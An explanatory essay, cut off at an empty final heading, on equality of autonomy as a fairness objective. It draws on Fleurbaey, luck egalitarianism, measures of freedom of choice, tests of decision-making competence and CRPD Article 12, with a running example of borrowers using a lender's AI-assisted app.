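# Equality of autonomy as a fairness objective, and its limits under unequal power and information

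## What equality of autonomy means and where the idea comes from

Equality of autonomy is the view that fairness depends on how much autonomy people have, and that everyone should have at least a minimum. Autonomy here means a person's real control over their own life, exercised through their own decisions. The view belongs to a long debate among economists and political philosophers about what egalitarians should equalise, such as income, welfare or opportunity. The French economist Marc Fleurbaey developed it in a 2008 book as an alternative to luck egalitarianism, the theory that only inequalities that come from luck rather than choice are unjust.

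Writers on AI ethics took up equality of autonomy in the early 2020s, while looking for a richer account of fairness than the statistical tests engineers run on algorithms. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) list it as a form of egalitarianism in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, a survey of ethical principles that designers might build into AI systems. They also write that autonomy fails as an ethical objective when one party has much more power and information than the other.

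### Luck egalitarianism

Nobody chooses the family, the country or the talents they are born with. John Rawls gave this idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which compares each person's starting point to the outcome of two lotteries, a social one that determines the circumstances of their birth and a natural one that determines their inborn abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, luck has been central to debates about justice ever since. G. A. Cohen, one of the philosophers who built on Rawls, held that the basic distinction for an egalitarian is "between choice and luck in the shaping of people's ...". On this view, it is unjust for someone to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own.

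Ronald Dworkin added a distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person should have foreseen the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how risks turn out when nobody took them on deliberately. Most luck egalitarians would compensate a farmer for the bad brute luck of losing a crop to a freak frost, but would not compensate a gambler for the bad option luck of losing a stake at roulette. The theory appeals to people partly because it supports large transfers to those born poor or disabled without making careful people pay for the losses of careless ones.

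The theory works only if luck can be separated from choice, and often it can't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people differ in talent, which they did not choose, and in effort, which we assume for the sake of argument that they did. A distribution that removes the effect of luck should reward people equally for equal effort, whatever their talent.

Adam has little talent, makes little effort and earns 10. Beatrice is talented, works hard and earns 30. Claude, who works hard but has little talent, and Dorothy, who is talented but makes little effort, earn 20 each. One way to remove the effect of luck in talent without changing the total is to pay the two hard workers 22.5 each and the other two 17.5 each.

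Now suppose talent affects effort. Adam and Beatrice would each work hard if talented and slack if not, but only Beatrice is talented. Claude works hard and Dorothy does not, regardless of talent. If rewards follow actual effort, Adam can complain that he differs from Beatrice only in talent, which he could not choose. If rewards follow the average of the effort each person would make with and without talent, Beatrice can complain that she works as hard as Claude but earns less. Someone has a reasonable complaint under either rule, though neither complaint refutes luck egalitarianism.

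Fleurbaey argues more broadly that it makes sense for people to bear the consequences of their choices only where they chose under equal conditions. A person with fewer opportunities than another is less responsible for what they chose, and a theory of responsibility that ignores this can easily become an excuse to blame poor people for their poverty.

### The motorcyclist without a helmet

Fleurbaey's best-known objection, from 1995, concerns someone who did choose freely. Albertsen and Nielsen (2020) quote the example at length in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* Bert, a fictional motorcyclist, had a normal upbringing and has freely become reckless. He rides without the helmet he owns, though the law requires it, because he enjoys the wind in his hair. One morning he ignores his mother's warning, rides carelessly, crashes and suffers serious head injuries. He will die without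 a costly operation, which he cannot afford and has no insurance to cover. Under the principle of equal opportunity that Fleurbaey was attacking, Bert has no claim on anybody else's money because he knew the risk and took it, so the hospital may leave him untreated without injustice.

Elizabeth Anderson later gave a similar example, in which a driver causes an accident with an illegal turn. The police tell the ambulance crew that he was at fault, and when the crew find that he is also uninsured, they leave him to die by the roadside. Philosophers call this kind of criticism the harshness objection. Intuition alone cannot settle it, because luck egalitarians can also appeal to intuition. If the ambulance crew can save either the reckless driver or the pedestrian he hit, but not both, many people think they should save the pedestrian. Responsibility therefore seems to matter to some degree,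 and critics have to explain why it should not count for as much as Bert's life.

Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, gives two reasons for treating the rider. One is that he has fallen below the threshold of a decent life, which society could guarantee to everyone whatever they have done. The other is that he was unlucky, because he chose to go without a helmet for a while but not to have a brain injury, and with a minimum of luck he would have come home unharmed.

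Most of the essay develops the argument about luck. Fleurbaey begins with how to measure a person's luck. He groups people who were identical before the outcome was known, including in their taste for risk, and ranks the members of each group by how well off they would end up if nobody compensated them for bad luck. A person's place in that ranking is their luck factor. For example, a rider at the bottom of a group of otherwise identical riders has the worst luck in that group.

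Fleurbaey then considers the two main accounts of responsibility. Cohen and others hold people responsible for what they control, and no one controls their place in the ranking. Dworkin holds people responsible for their goals and tastes, including a taste for risk, but hardly anyone wants to lose. Even if a person likes gambling, it makes no sense to say that they prefer the tenth percentile of outcomes to the fifteenth. Fleurbaey concludes that, on either account, people are never responsible for being unlucky, even when they are responsible for taking the risk.

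The problem with this conclusion is that it seems to rule out risk-taking. Dworkin argued that if winning gamblers had to share their winnings with the losers, nobody would gamble, and people who like a life of gambling could not have one. Fleurbaey accepts that governments may have to allow some risky activities for this reason, but he denies that this makes the losers responsible for their losses, because a good reason for a policy of permitting gambling does not settle whether the losers are to blame.

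Another invented case, from Albertsen and Nielsen, shows why the argument about luck was not enough on its own. Bullet Bob chooses a career in Russian roulette, playing in tournaments with bullets so thin that losers are more likely to be badly injured than killed, and eventually he loses. One revision of luck egalitarianism would give each person the expected outcome of their choices, so that the lucky compensate the unlucky among those who took the same risk. This might help Bert, whose crash was improbable, but it does much less for Bob, who should have expected a terrible result. Only a guarantee that applies regardless of what people choose would protect him.

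Luck egalitarians can supply such a guarantee themselves, and several do by adding a separate duty to meet basic needs. The hospital should then treat Bert for reasons other than justice between the lucky and the unlucky. Albertsen and Nielsen think this reply works well if the complaint is only that the outcome is so bad. They find the objection harder to answer when the complaint is mainly that leaving Bert to die fails to treat him as a moral equal, with the equal concern and respect on which any egalitarian theory should rest.

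Anderson wants to guarantee that everyone can take part in society as an equal. Luck egalitarians object that if the guaranteed level is high, others must keep paying to restore people to it, however foolishly or often they squander it. That seems unfair to those who pay. The same objection applies to any minimum that people cannot forfeit, including Fleurbaey's, and it is stronger the higher the minimum is.

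### Equal autonomy and its three conditions

In *Fairness, Responsibility, and Welfare* (2008), Fleurbaey asks what a fair distribution looks like when people are partly responsible for what they achieve, and builds a theory around responsibility, opportunities and freedom. Chapter 10 presents his alternative to luck egalitarianism. In a review of the book, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen describes this alternative as a theory of equal autonomy that includes equal status and a basic bundle of freedoms.

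The change from responsibility to autonomy addresses a problem broader than the helmet case. If people began with equal opportunities, luck egalitarianism has no principled objection to a society in which some later end up destitute or even enslaved. Fleurbaey thinks egalitarians who care about freedom should look at what the opportunities contain as well as who had access to them, and should step in when someone's basic autonomy is at stake. He also favours fresh starts, out of the same concern for freedom, for people whose earlier choices have left them with little.

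In AI ethics the theory usually appears as a short list. True equality, in the version that Woodgate and Ajmeri give, requires:

- a minimum level of autonomy
- a minimum variety and quality of options
- a minimum decision-making competence

Decision-making competence is the ability to understand options, weigh them by one's own values and act on the result. The options that matter are those a person can really take. They make up the person's menu, which may be much shorter than the list of what the law permits or a website displays.

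The list is supposed to explain what equality of autonomy requires, but its first item is autonomy. Anyone using it as a checklist has to decide what that item adds.

On one reading, requiring a minimum level of autonomy adds nothing to the conditions about options and competence. A person with enough good options, and enough competence to choose among them, has the minimum of autonomy by definition. Woodgate and Ajmeri's wording allows this reading, since they speak of a minimum level of autonomy "with" a minimum of options and of competence. The reading has a practical advantage for auditors, who need to examine only options and competence.

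The other reading takes the opening item to require independence from control by others. A slave with a kind and indulgent master may be free to choose among many occupations, studies and places to live, and may judge very well which would suit them. This slave passes the tests of options and competence, but the master can withdraw all of these options tomorrow. Philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to another person's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it. If autonomy is real control over one's own life, the slave does not have it, and the list needs a separate item to account for this. Philosophers who hold that autonomy is partly relational, meaning that it depends on a person's social relations as well as on their mind, would expect such an item.

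The second reading fits better with what is known of Fleurbaey's theory. He objects to luck egalitarianism partly because it tolerates slavery that arises from fair beginnings, and a theory that allowed slavery when it was comfortable enough would not answer that objection well. Equal status, which Lippert-Rasmussen names as part of the theory, also concerns how people relate to one another, and neither having many options nor having sound judgement guarantees it. This reading of the list is still an inference, because the list does not mention independence.

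Woodgate and Ajmeri treat a person's existing level of autonomy as a quantity that a system must know before it can apply the principle, which suggests that autonomy is something more than options and competence. Yet they define it as the extent to which an agent's actions are free, meaning that the agent has reasons for them. A slave can have excellent reasons for what they do, so this definition does not capture independence either. It is closer to competence, which is already on the list.

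Anyone judging a real system would be safer checking independence separately. The check is unnecessary if the narrower reading is right, but it takes little time. If the broader reading is right, auditors who skip the check will pass systems that put people in the power of whoever runs them. People still dispute whether a minimum of anything should be called equality, but that dispute does not affect what the conditions mean.

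### Who claimed that autonomy fails

An asymmetry of power exists when one party can set terms that the other cannot refuse without unbearable consequences. An asymmetry of information exists when one party knows much more about the options, or about the other party, and can choose what to reveal. Woodgate and Ajmeri write that when both asymmetries are significant, autonomy in rational decision-makers "fails as an ethical objective". They cite Fleurbaey's 2008 book for this claim and for the three conditions.

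The credit to Fleurbaey is doubtful. The claim had already appeared, in a milder form, in the 2021 work on fairness in lending algorithms that Woodgate and Ajmeri draw on for their account of equality of autonomy. In that version, autonomy in rational decision-making "falters" when the asymmetry is significant. The 2021 work cites Fleurbaey repeatedly for other ideas, including the three conditions, but gives no source for this sentence. The next sentence cites David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) for contractarian accounts of fairness, which assume two equal parties who exchange one resource for another. Gauthier tried to derive morality from the bargain that rational, self-interested people would strike with one another.

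These texts suggest that AI ethicists made the claim about asymmetry themselves, with vulnerable borrowers in mind, and contrasted it with Gauthier's picture of equal bargainers. A year later, the claim appeared with a stronger verb and was attributed to Fleurbaey. Neither text contains evidence that Fleurbaey thought autonomy should stop being an aim wherever power is unequal. That view would be surprising from him, since he objects that luck egalitarians leave some people at the mercy of others, and his remedy is a guaranteed minimum of autonomy.

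The difference between "falters" and "fails" also matters for design. If autonomy falters under unequal power, a designer may still pursue it and add other protections where it is inadequate, but if it fails, the designer needs a different objective. The cases behind the 2021 wording are payday lenders who target people without access to banks, firms that market insurance to the recently bereaved, and sellers of complex financial products whose customers cannot understand the risks. These cases show that something goes wrong when a stronger party deals with a weaker one, but they do not by themselves show that autonomy was the wrong goal for the weaker party.

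### Two borrowers and one lender

Ana and Ben each need to borrow 500 for a month. Both use the same lender's app, where an AI assistant presents the loans and answers questions about them. Ana can also borrow from a credit union, a cooperative that lends to its members, but Ben cannot. The credit union is Ana's outside option, the best thing she can do if she refuses the lender's offer. Ben's outside option is whatever he can manage without either loan.

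Most research on fairness in machine learning would lead an auditor to compare how this lender treats different groups. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply, and the lender approves 60 of each. The approval rates are equal, so the lender satisfies the metric known as demographic parity. Another common metric, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, so a lender that rejected a larger share of these women than of these men would fail it. These metrics can expose discrimination that no single applicant could detect. But they describe the lender's decisions, and an auditor could compute them all without learning that Ana can go elsewhere and Ben cannot. Equality of autonomy concerns each person's options, how well they understand them, and their freedom from the lender's control. As Woodgate and Ajmeri point out, this makes it a principle of individual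 fairness only, and it inherits the weaknesses of individual fairness. It is also much harder to compute than the group metrics. In a review covering 60 papers, they found no example of anyone putting it into practice.

Suppose the lender approves Ana and Ben on identical terms. A luck egalitarian would want to know why Ben can't use the credit union. If he lives outside the area it serves, he has a complaint about luck, though perhaps not one against the lender. If the credit union expelled him for borrowing recklessly, he may have no complaint at all. Someone who judges by equality of autonomy would also want to know this history, since it may show how free his earlier choices were, but would not decide on that basis alone. Ben needs 500 this month, and he has only one lender to ask and only that lender's assistant to advise him. If that leaves him below the minimum, he has a claim to something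 better even if the expulsion was his own fault.

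## Checking that people have varied and good options

Whether Ben falls below the minimum depends partly on which loans he can actually take. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard account of why people's options matter. He held that an autonomous person needs suitable mental capacities, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The hard part has been defining an adequate range.

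### Why autonomy needs options

Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to keep him alive. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but nothing more important. Raz also imagined a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously, but they are all about surviving the next attack. Neither person has an adequate range of options. People need choices about both large and small matters, including some that are not forced on them by an emergency.

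Some philosophers think autonomy requires only a certain psychology, and others add independence from other people. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall uses the example of a man trapped in a pit to argue that even both together are not enough. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and his mind works well, yet he cannot lead his life on his own terms.

Wall also considers someone who wrongly believes they have several options, thinks them over, and happens to pick the only one actually available. The mistake doesn't change the decision or its result, but if the person learned of it, they would feel that the choice had lacked something, because autonomy depends partly on what would have happened if they had decided differently. An app can easily put Ben in this position by showing him a credit union loan that he couldn't actually get. If he prefers the lender's loan, he may never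 find out that he had no alternative.

Under Raz's test of adequacy, a person's options over a lifetime should allow them to use all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, and also to leave any of them undeveloped. These drives include moving about, using the senses and the imagination, forming attachments and occupying the mind. Wall objects that an Old Order Amish community seems to pass this test, though few people would say it supports autonomy. He also objects that the test concerns human beings in general, while what people need depends on their existing commitments. If market pressure closes family farms, a man who has built his life around one loses what Wall calls a vital option, one that he needs but his neighbour would not miss.

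He concludes that there may be no range of options adequate for everyone in a modern society, which is a serious problem for any attempt to guarantee a minimum. A minimum can still be worth having if it covers needs that most people share, but a person who meets it may still lack the options their own life requires.

### Counting the options

The lender's app lists six loans. Five are the lender's own near-identical products, and the sixth is the credit union's loan, which Ben cannot get. Suppose borrowing 500 for a month costs between 74 and 76 with each of the lender's products, and 10 with the credit union. Both borrowers see six loans, so a count of the list shows no difference between them. Counting only the loans each can get gives Ana six and Ben five, which still makes their positions look similar.

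Counting is crude, but it follows from assumptions that seem reasonable one at a time. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, does not change how they rank against each other.

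Counting the options is the only way to rank menus that satisfies all three axioms. Suppose there are four loans, a, b, c and d. By the first axiom, the menu {a} ties with {c}. Add b to both, and by the third axiom {a, b} ties with {b, c}. The first axiom also makes {b} tie with {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, although they have no loans in common and we know nothing about any of the loans. Repeating the argument shows that all menus of the same size tie. The second axiom ranks two options above one, and adding another option to each side ranks three above two, and so on.

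Pattanaik and Xu called the counting principle naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tested which axiom was responsible by weakening the others. If an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, only two rankings remain: the count, and a ranking in which all menus tie. If the third axiom also covers adding options but not removing them, the remaining rankings include capped counts, which rise with each option up to some number and then stay constant. All of these rankings ignore what the options are like. Foster therefore blames the first axiom, which treats a menu with only a ruinous loan as equal to a menu with only a cheap loan.

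The philosopher Nicolas Côté thinks this axiom is beyond serious doubt. He holds in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021) that people who can do only one thing have no freedom of choice, whatever that thing is. The disagreement matters less for equality of autonomy, which requires good options as well as varied ones. If Ben could get only the credit union's loan, he would have no choice of loan, but he would be 64 better off than with the cheapest of the lender's five.

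Extra options can also be worthless or harmful. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that someone who already has interesting options gains no freedom from the added option of being beheaded at dawn. Wall worries more about enticing options, which people tend to take, sometimes against their own plans. Suppose that on the day Ben's payment was due, the app offered him a button to roll his debt into a larger loan. He would have one more option but might end up with less control over his next month.

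### Valuing the best option

Economists have traditionally valued a menu by its best option, because they expect people to take it. By cost alone, Ana's best option is a loan at 10 and Ben's is a loan at 74. Comparing best options is easy and shows a difference that does not appear in the count.

The weakness of this rule is that it gives no value to any option on the menu except the person's favourite. Foster describes Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under this rule, a society that let her become only an engineer would serve her as well as one that also offered her many other careers. An AI assistant that could predict which loan Ana would choose could hide all the others from her, and the rule would still rate her menu just as highly.

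The other options matter partly because people may not know what they will want. Jill, for example, might come to prefer teaching. Foster considers a stricter test, in which one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference she might have. A menu with one excellent option passes easily if all her possible preferences favour that option, but if they differ widely, she needs a varied menu. The test often can't rank two menus, because one may be better if Jill prefers teaching and the other if she prefers engineering.

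Other rules combine the number of options with their quality. Suppose a borrower prefers loan x to loan y, and y to z. A rule that puts quality first ranks the menu {x} above {y, z}, while a rule that puts number first ranks {y, z} above {x}. A more cautious rule ranks one menu above another only if the first does at least as well on both measures, so it does not rank these two. Keeping the measures separate suits a minimum standard for both variety and quality, because a menu with plenty of one and hardly any of the other does not meet that standard.

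### Measuring how different the options are

A person who can travel by red car or train has more freedom than one who can travel by red car or blue car, although both have two options. Bervoets and Gravel (2006) use this example in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* to show that counting options ignores how similar they are. The simplest remedy, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, is to group similar options and count the groups. The lender's five loans form one group and the credit union's loan forms another, so Ana has two distinct options and Ben has one.

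This method treats any two options as either similar or dissimilar. Bervoets and Gravel wanted to use finer judgements, such as that walking differs more from taking a train than cycling does from driving. They examined a rule that ranks menus by how much their two most dissimilar options differ. But if walking and taking a train are the most dissimilar pair, the rule ranks a menu with only those two as equal to one that also includes cycling and driving. Breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs would partly fix this.

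Another idea is that a new option adds more variety the less it resembles its closest match on the existing menu. Martin van Hees proved that no consistent ranking of menus can always follow this idea once there are at least four options. Measuring variety physically also has problems. The philosopher Ian Carter measures freedom by how much space and time a person's possible actions and their effects would occupy, and he expects similar actions to overlap more than dissimilar ones. Côté replies that meals at two pizzerias in different streets hardly overlap, although they are much alike. Playing chess, marking essays and watching a film have little in common but overlap a great deal when done at the same computer.

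No formula can tell an auditor which loans are really different, because that depends on what people want loans for. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) describes an exercise from a Cambridge course that shows how easily appearances mislead. One volunteer chose from a single black pen, another from two black pens, and a third from a red pen and a blue pen. The audience usually agreed that the first had no choice and the third did, but split about evenly over the second. Then the volunteers wrote their initials, which all came out in black because the lecturers had changed the cartridges. In all the years they ran the exercise, nobody in the audience had asked what colour the pens wrote in.

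Chiodo says that the third volunteer had a distinguishable choice but not a meaningful one, because the difference between the pens didn't affect what they were for. Similarly, the lender's five loans may have different names and payment dates, but a borrower has little meaningful choice if they all have the same cost, late-payment penalty and debt collector.

### Whether this person can reach them

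Ben cannot get the credit union's loan, so it is easy to remove it from his menu. Often the obstacle is only partial. Côté (2020), in *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, compares Resolute Regina with Weak-Willed Willy. Every night for a week, each can complete job applications, solve logic problems, work on essays or go out drinking with friends. Both would enjoy going out most, but both judge that their deadlines matter more and resolve to work. Regina nearly always does so, while Willy nearly always gives in and goes out.

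All the rules above would rate these two menus as equal, because they treat an option as either on a menu or off it. Côté instead gives each option a grade from 0 to 1, which is the chance that the person will succeed in choosing it if they intend to. Adding up the grades gives the menu's score. If Regina is certain to manage whichever of the four options she intends, her menu scores 4. If Willy is certain to manage going out but has only a one in five chance of managing each kind of work, his scores 1.6.

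Côté argues that Willy's weak will makes some options harder for him to reach. Côté therefore rejects the objection that Willy, with nothing outside him standing in his way, is just as free as Regina and merely uses his freedom badly. Temptation also affects Willy's competence to decide, so an auditor who counts it against his options should not count it again under competence.

The same grades can describe outside obstacles. A commentary on the article, *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), applies them to two people with the same tastes, one of whom is poorer and must work longer and harder to reach the same options. The commentary also points out that adding up grades can, oddly, give a higher score to a person who has no choice. Someone with one option that they are certain to get scores 1, while someone with four options at 0.2 each scores 0.8. For a minimum, it makes more sense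 to count the distinct options a person has a good chance of getting.

An auditor could estimate that chance from records by finding the share of applicants for the credit union's loan who received it. The figure will usually be too high, because people who expect a refusal tend not to apply. Asking a random sample of borrowers to apply, and helping them finish the form, would give a better estimate of who can get the loan. But the help would hide how difficult the form is, so the auditor should record how many borrowers needed it.

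### Fairness between menus

Fleurbaey argues that menus can be unfair even when everyone can reach the same options. Suppose women prefer lower-paid jobs more often than men do. Someone who looks only at access may conclude that the pay gap results from free choice and is nobody's concern. One reply is that social pressure may have shaped the preference. Fleurbaey adds that even if the preference is genuine, a menu is worth less to a person when the jobs they prefer offer worse rewards.

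For example, suppose nursing pays 30 and engineering pays 50, and both are open to anyone. A person who prefers engineering gets the work they like and 50, while a person who prefers nursing has to give up 20 to do it. Moving some women into engineering and some men into nursing would even out the gender balance in each job, but anyone who preferred nursing would still have to give up 20. The complaint is about what nursing offers, so the remedy is to improve its pay or conditions.

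This argument conflicts with Dworkin's view that people are responsible for their tastes. If someone wants to write poetry that hardly anyone will buy, it is not obvious that others should make up the difference in income. Fleurbaey's argument therefore depends on showing that the better reward for the other job is unfair. That is easier to show if nursing pays badly because women do most of it than if engineering pays well because the training is long and hard.

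In lending, the argument applies to people whose needs the available products don't meet. Many Muslims believe their religion forbids paying interest. If every loan in an app charges interest, these customers can apply for any of them but have none they are willing to take. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this, because those rates exclude people who never apply.

### When more options are a burden

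Foster assumes, in a footnote, that the extra time and effort of comparing options do not outweigh the benefit of a larger menu. The best-known evidence against this assumption is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting stall in a grocery shop, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one.

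Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. Some experiments found overload, while others found that people did better with more options. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants to explain the variation. Larger menus were more likely to cause overload when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to decide with as little effort as possible. Once the researchers took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant.

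Long menus are therefore not harmful in general, but all four conditions may well hold for a person choosing a loan in a hurry. But these studies measured outcomes such as satisfaction, regret and putting off a decision, and someone can find a large menu tiresome while still gaining more control over their life from it. The objection is a good reason to remove duplicates, but not to remove options that differ. Replacing the lender's five loans with one would leave Ana with two options that are as distinct as before and much easier to compare. Removing the credit union's loan would shorten the list by only one item and leave her in Ben's position.

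### Signs of a poor menu in a real system

Duplicates are the easiest problem to find. An auditor can ignore the names of the loans and group them by total cost, length, penalties and the company that ends up holding the debt, since one firm may sell the same product under several brands. If six loans fall into two groups, the lender should not describe them as six choices.

Defaults that nearly everyone keeps are harder to interpret. Suppose the app adds payment insurance to each loan unless the borrower unticks a box, and 97% of borrowers leave it ticked. They may want the insurance, or they may not have noticed the box. The lender can find out by showing a random half of new borrowers an empty box. If about 97% of them tick it, the default matches what people want. If only 5% do, most borrowers keep whichever setting they are shown, so leaving the box ticked is not evidence that they chose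 the insurance.

Another warning sign is an option that no one in a particular group takes, provided the group is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose 10% of all borrowers take the credit union's loan, but none from Ben's district do. If borrowers from the district were as likely as anyone else to take the loan, this would happen about 35% of the time with 10 borrowers and about 0.5% of the time with 50. With a result as unlikely as the second, the auditor should ask people in the district whether they knew about the loan, whether they wanted it, and what happened if they applied. If they knew about it and did not want it, the auditor should ask what kind of loan they would have wanted.

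## Checking and supporting people's competence to decide

A person can have good and varied options and still be unable to choose among them. Equality of autonomy therefore also requires some minimum competence to make decisions. Doctors and lawyers usually call this competence "capacity", and they have long tested for it because a patient's consent to treatment is valid only if the patient was able to give it.

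### How medicine and law test competence

Nearly all theorists accept four abilities as parts of competence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*:

- understanding the relevant facts
- appreciating that those facts apply to oneself
- reasoning about the options, for instance by weighing risks against benefits
- expressing a choice

Appreciation is easy to confuse with understanding. In one case, surgeons wanted to amputate the gangrenous feet of an elderly woman with dementia. She understood their reasons well enough to repeat them, including the danger that she would die, but she did not believe them and kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed.

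Some theorists want appreciation to include imagining what each outcome would feel like. Psychologists have found that most people predict their future feelings badly, so a test this strict would disqualify much of the population. Any acceptable test has to find most adults competent most of the time. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, likewise describe the threshold for the capacity for self-government as low enough that adults can generally meet it.

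The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, contains an influential version of the test. A person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Remembering the information for a short time can be enough. The information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding, so Ben would need to understand what a loan costs, what happens if he pays late, and what happens if he does not borrow.

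Doctors and courts apply such tests to one decision at a time. Someone may be able to decide on a small loan but not a mortgage, or may be drowsy after taking medicine and clear-headed a few hours later. For this reason, specialists no longer accept the mini-mental state examination as a test of competence to decide on treatment. In it, patients say where they are and count back from 100 in sevens, which reveals general confusion but not whether they can make a particular decision. Although the abilities come in degrees, the verdict has to be yes or no because someone must have the final say.

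An unwise choice does not prove incompetence under the Act. Most clinicians also judge how a patient decides rather than what they decide, so a believer can refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons. The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert would sometimes judge the choice itself. They describe a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it helped her before and nothing else has worked. Her refusal fits what she cares about most now, but they would call her incompetent because most reasonable people would think her choice irrational. The objection is that this standard lets the majority overrule anyone with unusual values.

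Theorists also dispute whether the required level of competence should rise with the risk. Critics point out that danger does not change a person's abilities. A cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times in ten is equally skilled whether breakfast or a place at chef school depends on it. Supporters can accept this and still require a lower chance of error when a mistake would do more harm. On their view, a person might be competent to accept a safe treatment but not to refuse it, if refusing is riskier.

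Medical tests of competence assess patients only up to the point of expressing a choice, because staff then carry it out, but borrowers have to carry out their own choices. If Ben decides against payment insurance but cannot find out how to cancel it, he lacks part of the competence he needs, and a test of his understanding would not reveal this.

Passing a competence test also does not prove that a decision is autonomous. Rubel and his co-authors imagine an employer who keeps a skilled employee in a junior post by promoting others, until the employee comes to think the better jobs were unattractive anyway. This employee may understand and reason well. The philosopher John Christman therefore requires authenticity as well as competence, meaning that people would not feel alienated from their values if they reflected on how they came to hold them.

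### A test to pass or a level to reach

Suppose Ben cannot work out what he would owe if he paid a month late. The lender could treat competence as a test that people must pass before their decisions count, and reject his application. But if competence is a level that the system must help people reach, the lender needs to explain the penalty better.

The case for testing competence is that some people cannot make some decisions, however much help they get. Someone with advanced dementia may sign a loan agreement without any idea of what it is, and treating the signature as a choice would only help the lender collect the debt. A test identifies people who need protection from being held to such agreements.

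The case against relying on a competence test is that the result depends on the explanation given as well as on the person. Failing the test also takes control away from people who often have little already. Equality of autonomy also favours help, because a person below the minimum of competence has a claim to assistance. A lender who used the minimum only to turn people away would be treating their lack of autonomy as a reason to give them less.

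English law combines the two approaches. People must presume that an adult is competent, and may not conclude otherwise until all practicable steps to help the adult decide have failed. According to the official notes to the Act, these steps might include finding surroundings where the person is comfortable and bringing in an expert to help them express their views. Someone else may decide only after that, and must do so in the person's best interests and with regard to their wishes and values.

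### Article 12 and supported decision-making

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities puts more emphasis on support. Unlike most legal systems, it distinguishes a person's decision-making skills from their legal capacity, which is the standing to hold rights and the power to exercise them, for example by signing a contract. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. The article specifically mentions equal access to bank loans and mortgages.

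Governments and disability organisations negotiated the treaty between 2002 and 2006. Earlier UN declarations had accepted guardianship, in which a court or official appoints someone to decide for a disabled person. The disability organisations wanted to abolish guardianship, while many governments wanted to keep it for exceptional cases. Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, recount that the chairman asked whether "100 per cent support" would not amount to deciding for the person. A representative of the organisations replied that a need for 100 per cent support would fall to 99 per cent, then 98, and so on.

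The treaty's final text does not state whether guardianship may continue. When ratifying it, eight countries, including Canada, Australia and Norway, declared that they understood it to allow some form of guardianship, substituted decisions or loss of legal capacity.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, rejected that reading in its *General comment No. 1* (2014). It held that governments must replace guardianship with supported decision-making, and that offering support alongside guardianship is not enough. The committee opposed making legal capacity depend on competence tests for two main reasons. Officials apply the tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and those who fail lose a basic right on the assumption that one person can accurately assess the inner workings of another's mind.

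Under supported decision-making, a person might choose a trusted friend to go through a contract with them, or a bank might provide a sign-language interpreter. The support must be free or nearly free, and the person may refuse it. Supporters must follow the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of what is best. If serious effort fails to establish what the person wants, they must act on the best interpretation of the person's will. Safeguards against pressure must still leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

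This reply does not fully answer the chairman's question. When someone cannot communicate at all, a supporter who interprets their wishes is making much of the decision, and calling this support could make the supporter's power harder to scrutinise. Another objection is that most people would stop a confused person from jumping off a high building. Some advocates of Article 12 accept this and propose a rule that allows intervention against imminent and serious harm to anyone, disabled or not. The rule would not single out disabled people, but officials could still apply it mainly to them or use it to restrict more people than before.

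Critics of the committee also deny that competence tests are inherently discriminatory, because people without disabilities can fail them too. A heart drug can cause delirium, for example, and a drunk person may be unable to make decisions. Defenders reply that these people lose control for a few hours, whereas disabled people have lost the right to marry or have spent years in institutions. Carers also see more of disabled people's decisions, so they have more occasions to question them. A test that formally applies to everyone can therefore affect mainly disabled people.

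By 2018, no country had entirely abolished substituted decision-making, but the committee has kept its position. The International Disability Alliance's (2025) collection of the committee's findings on Article 12 includes a criticism of Kiribati for its lack of support, which leaves families and others to decide for disabled people.

The arguments against a competence test are stronger when a lender runs it than when a court does. A court can hear evidence from both sides, while a lender has money at stake and may never meet the borrower. An AI assistant that detects a borrower's confusion could reasonably offer a simpler explanation or a referral to an independent adviser, but it has much weaker grounds for deciding that the borrower's wishes no longer count.

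### Evidence that support works

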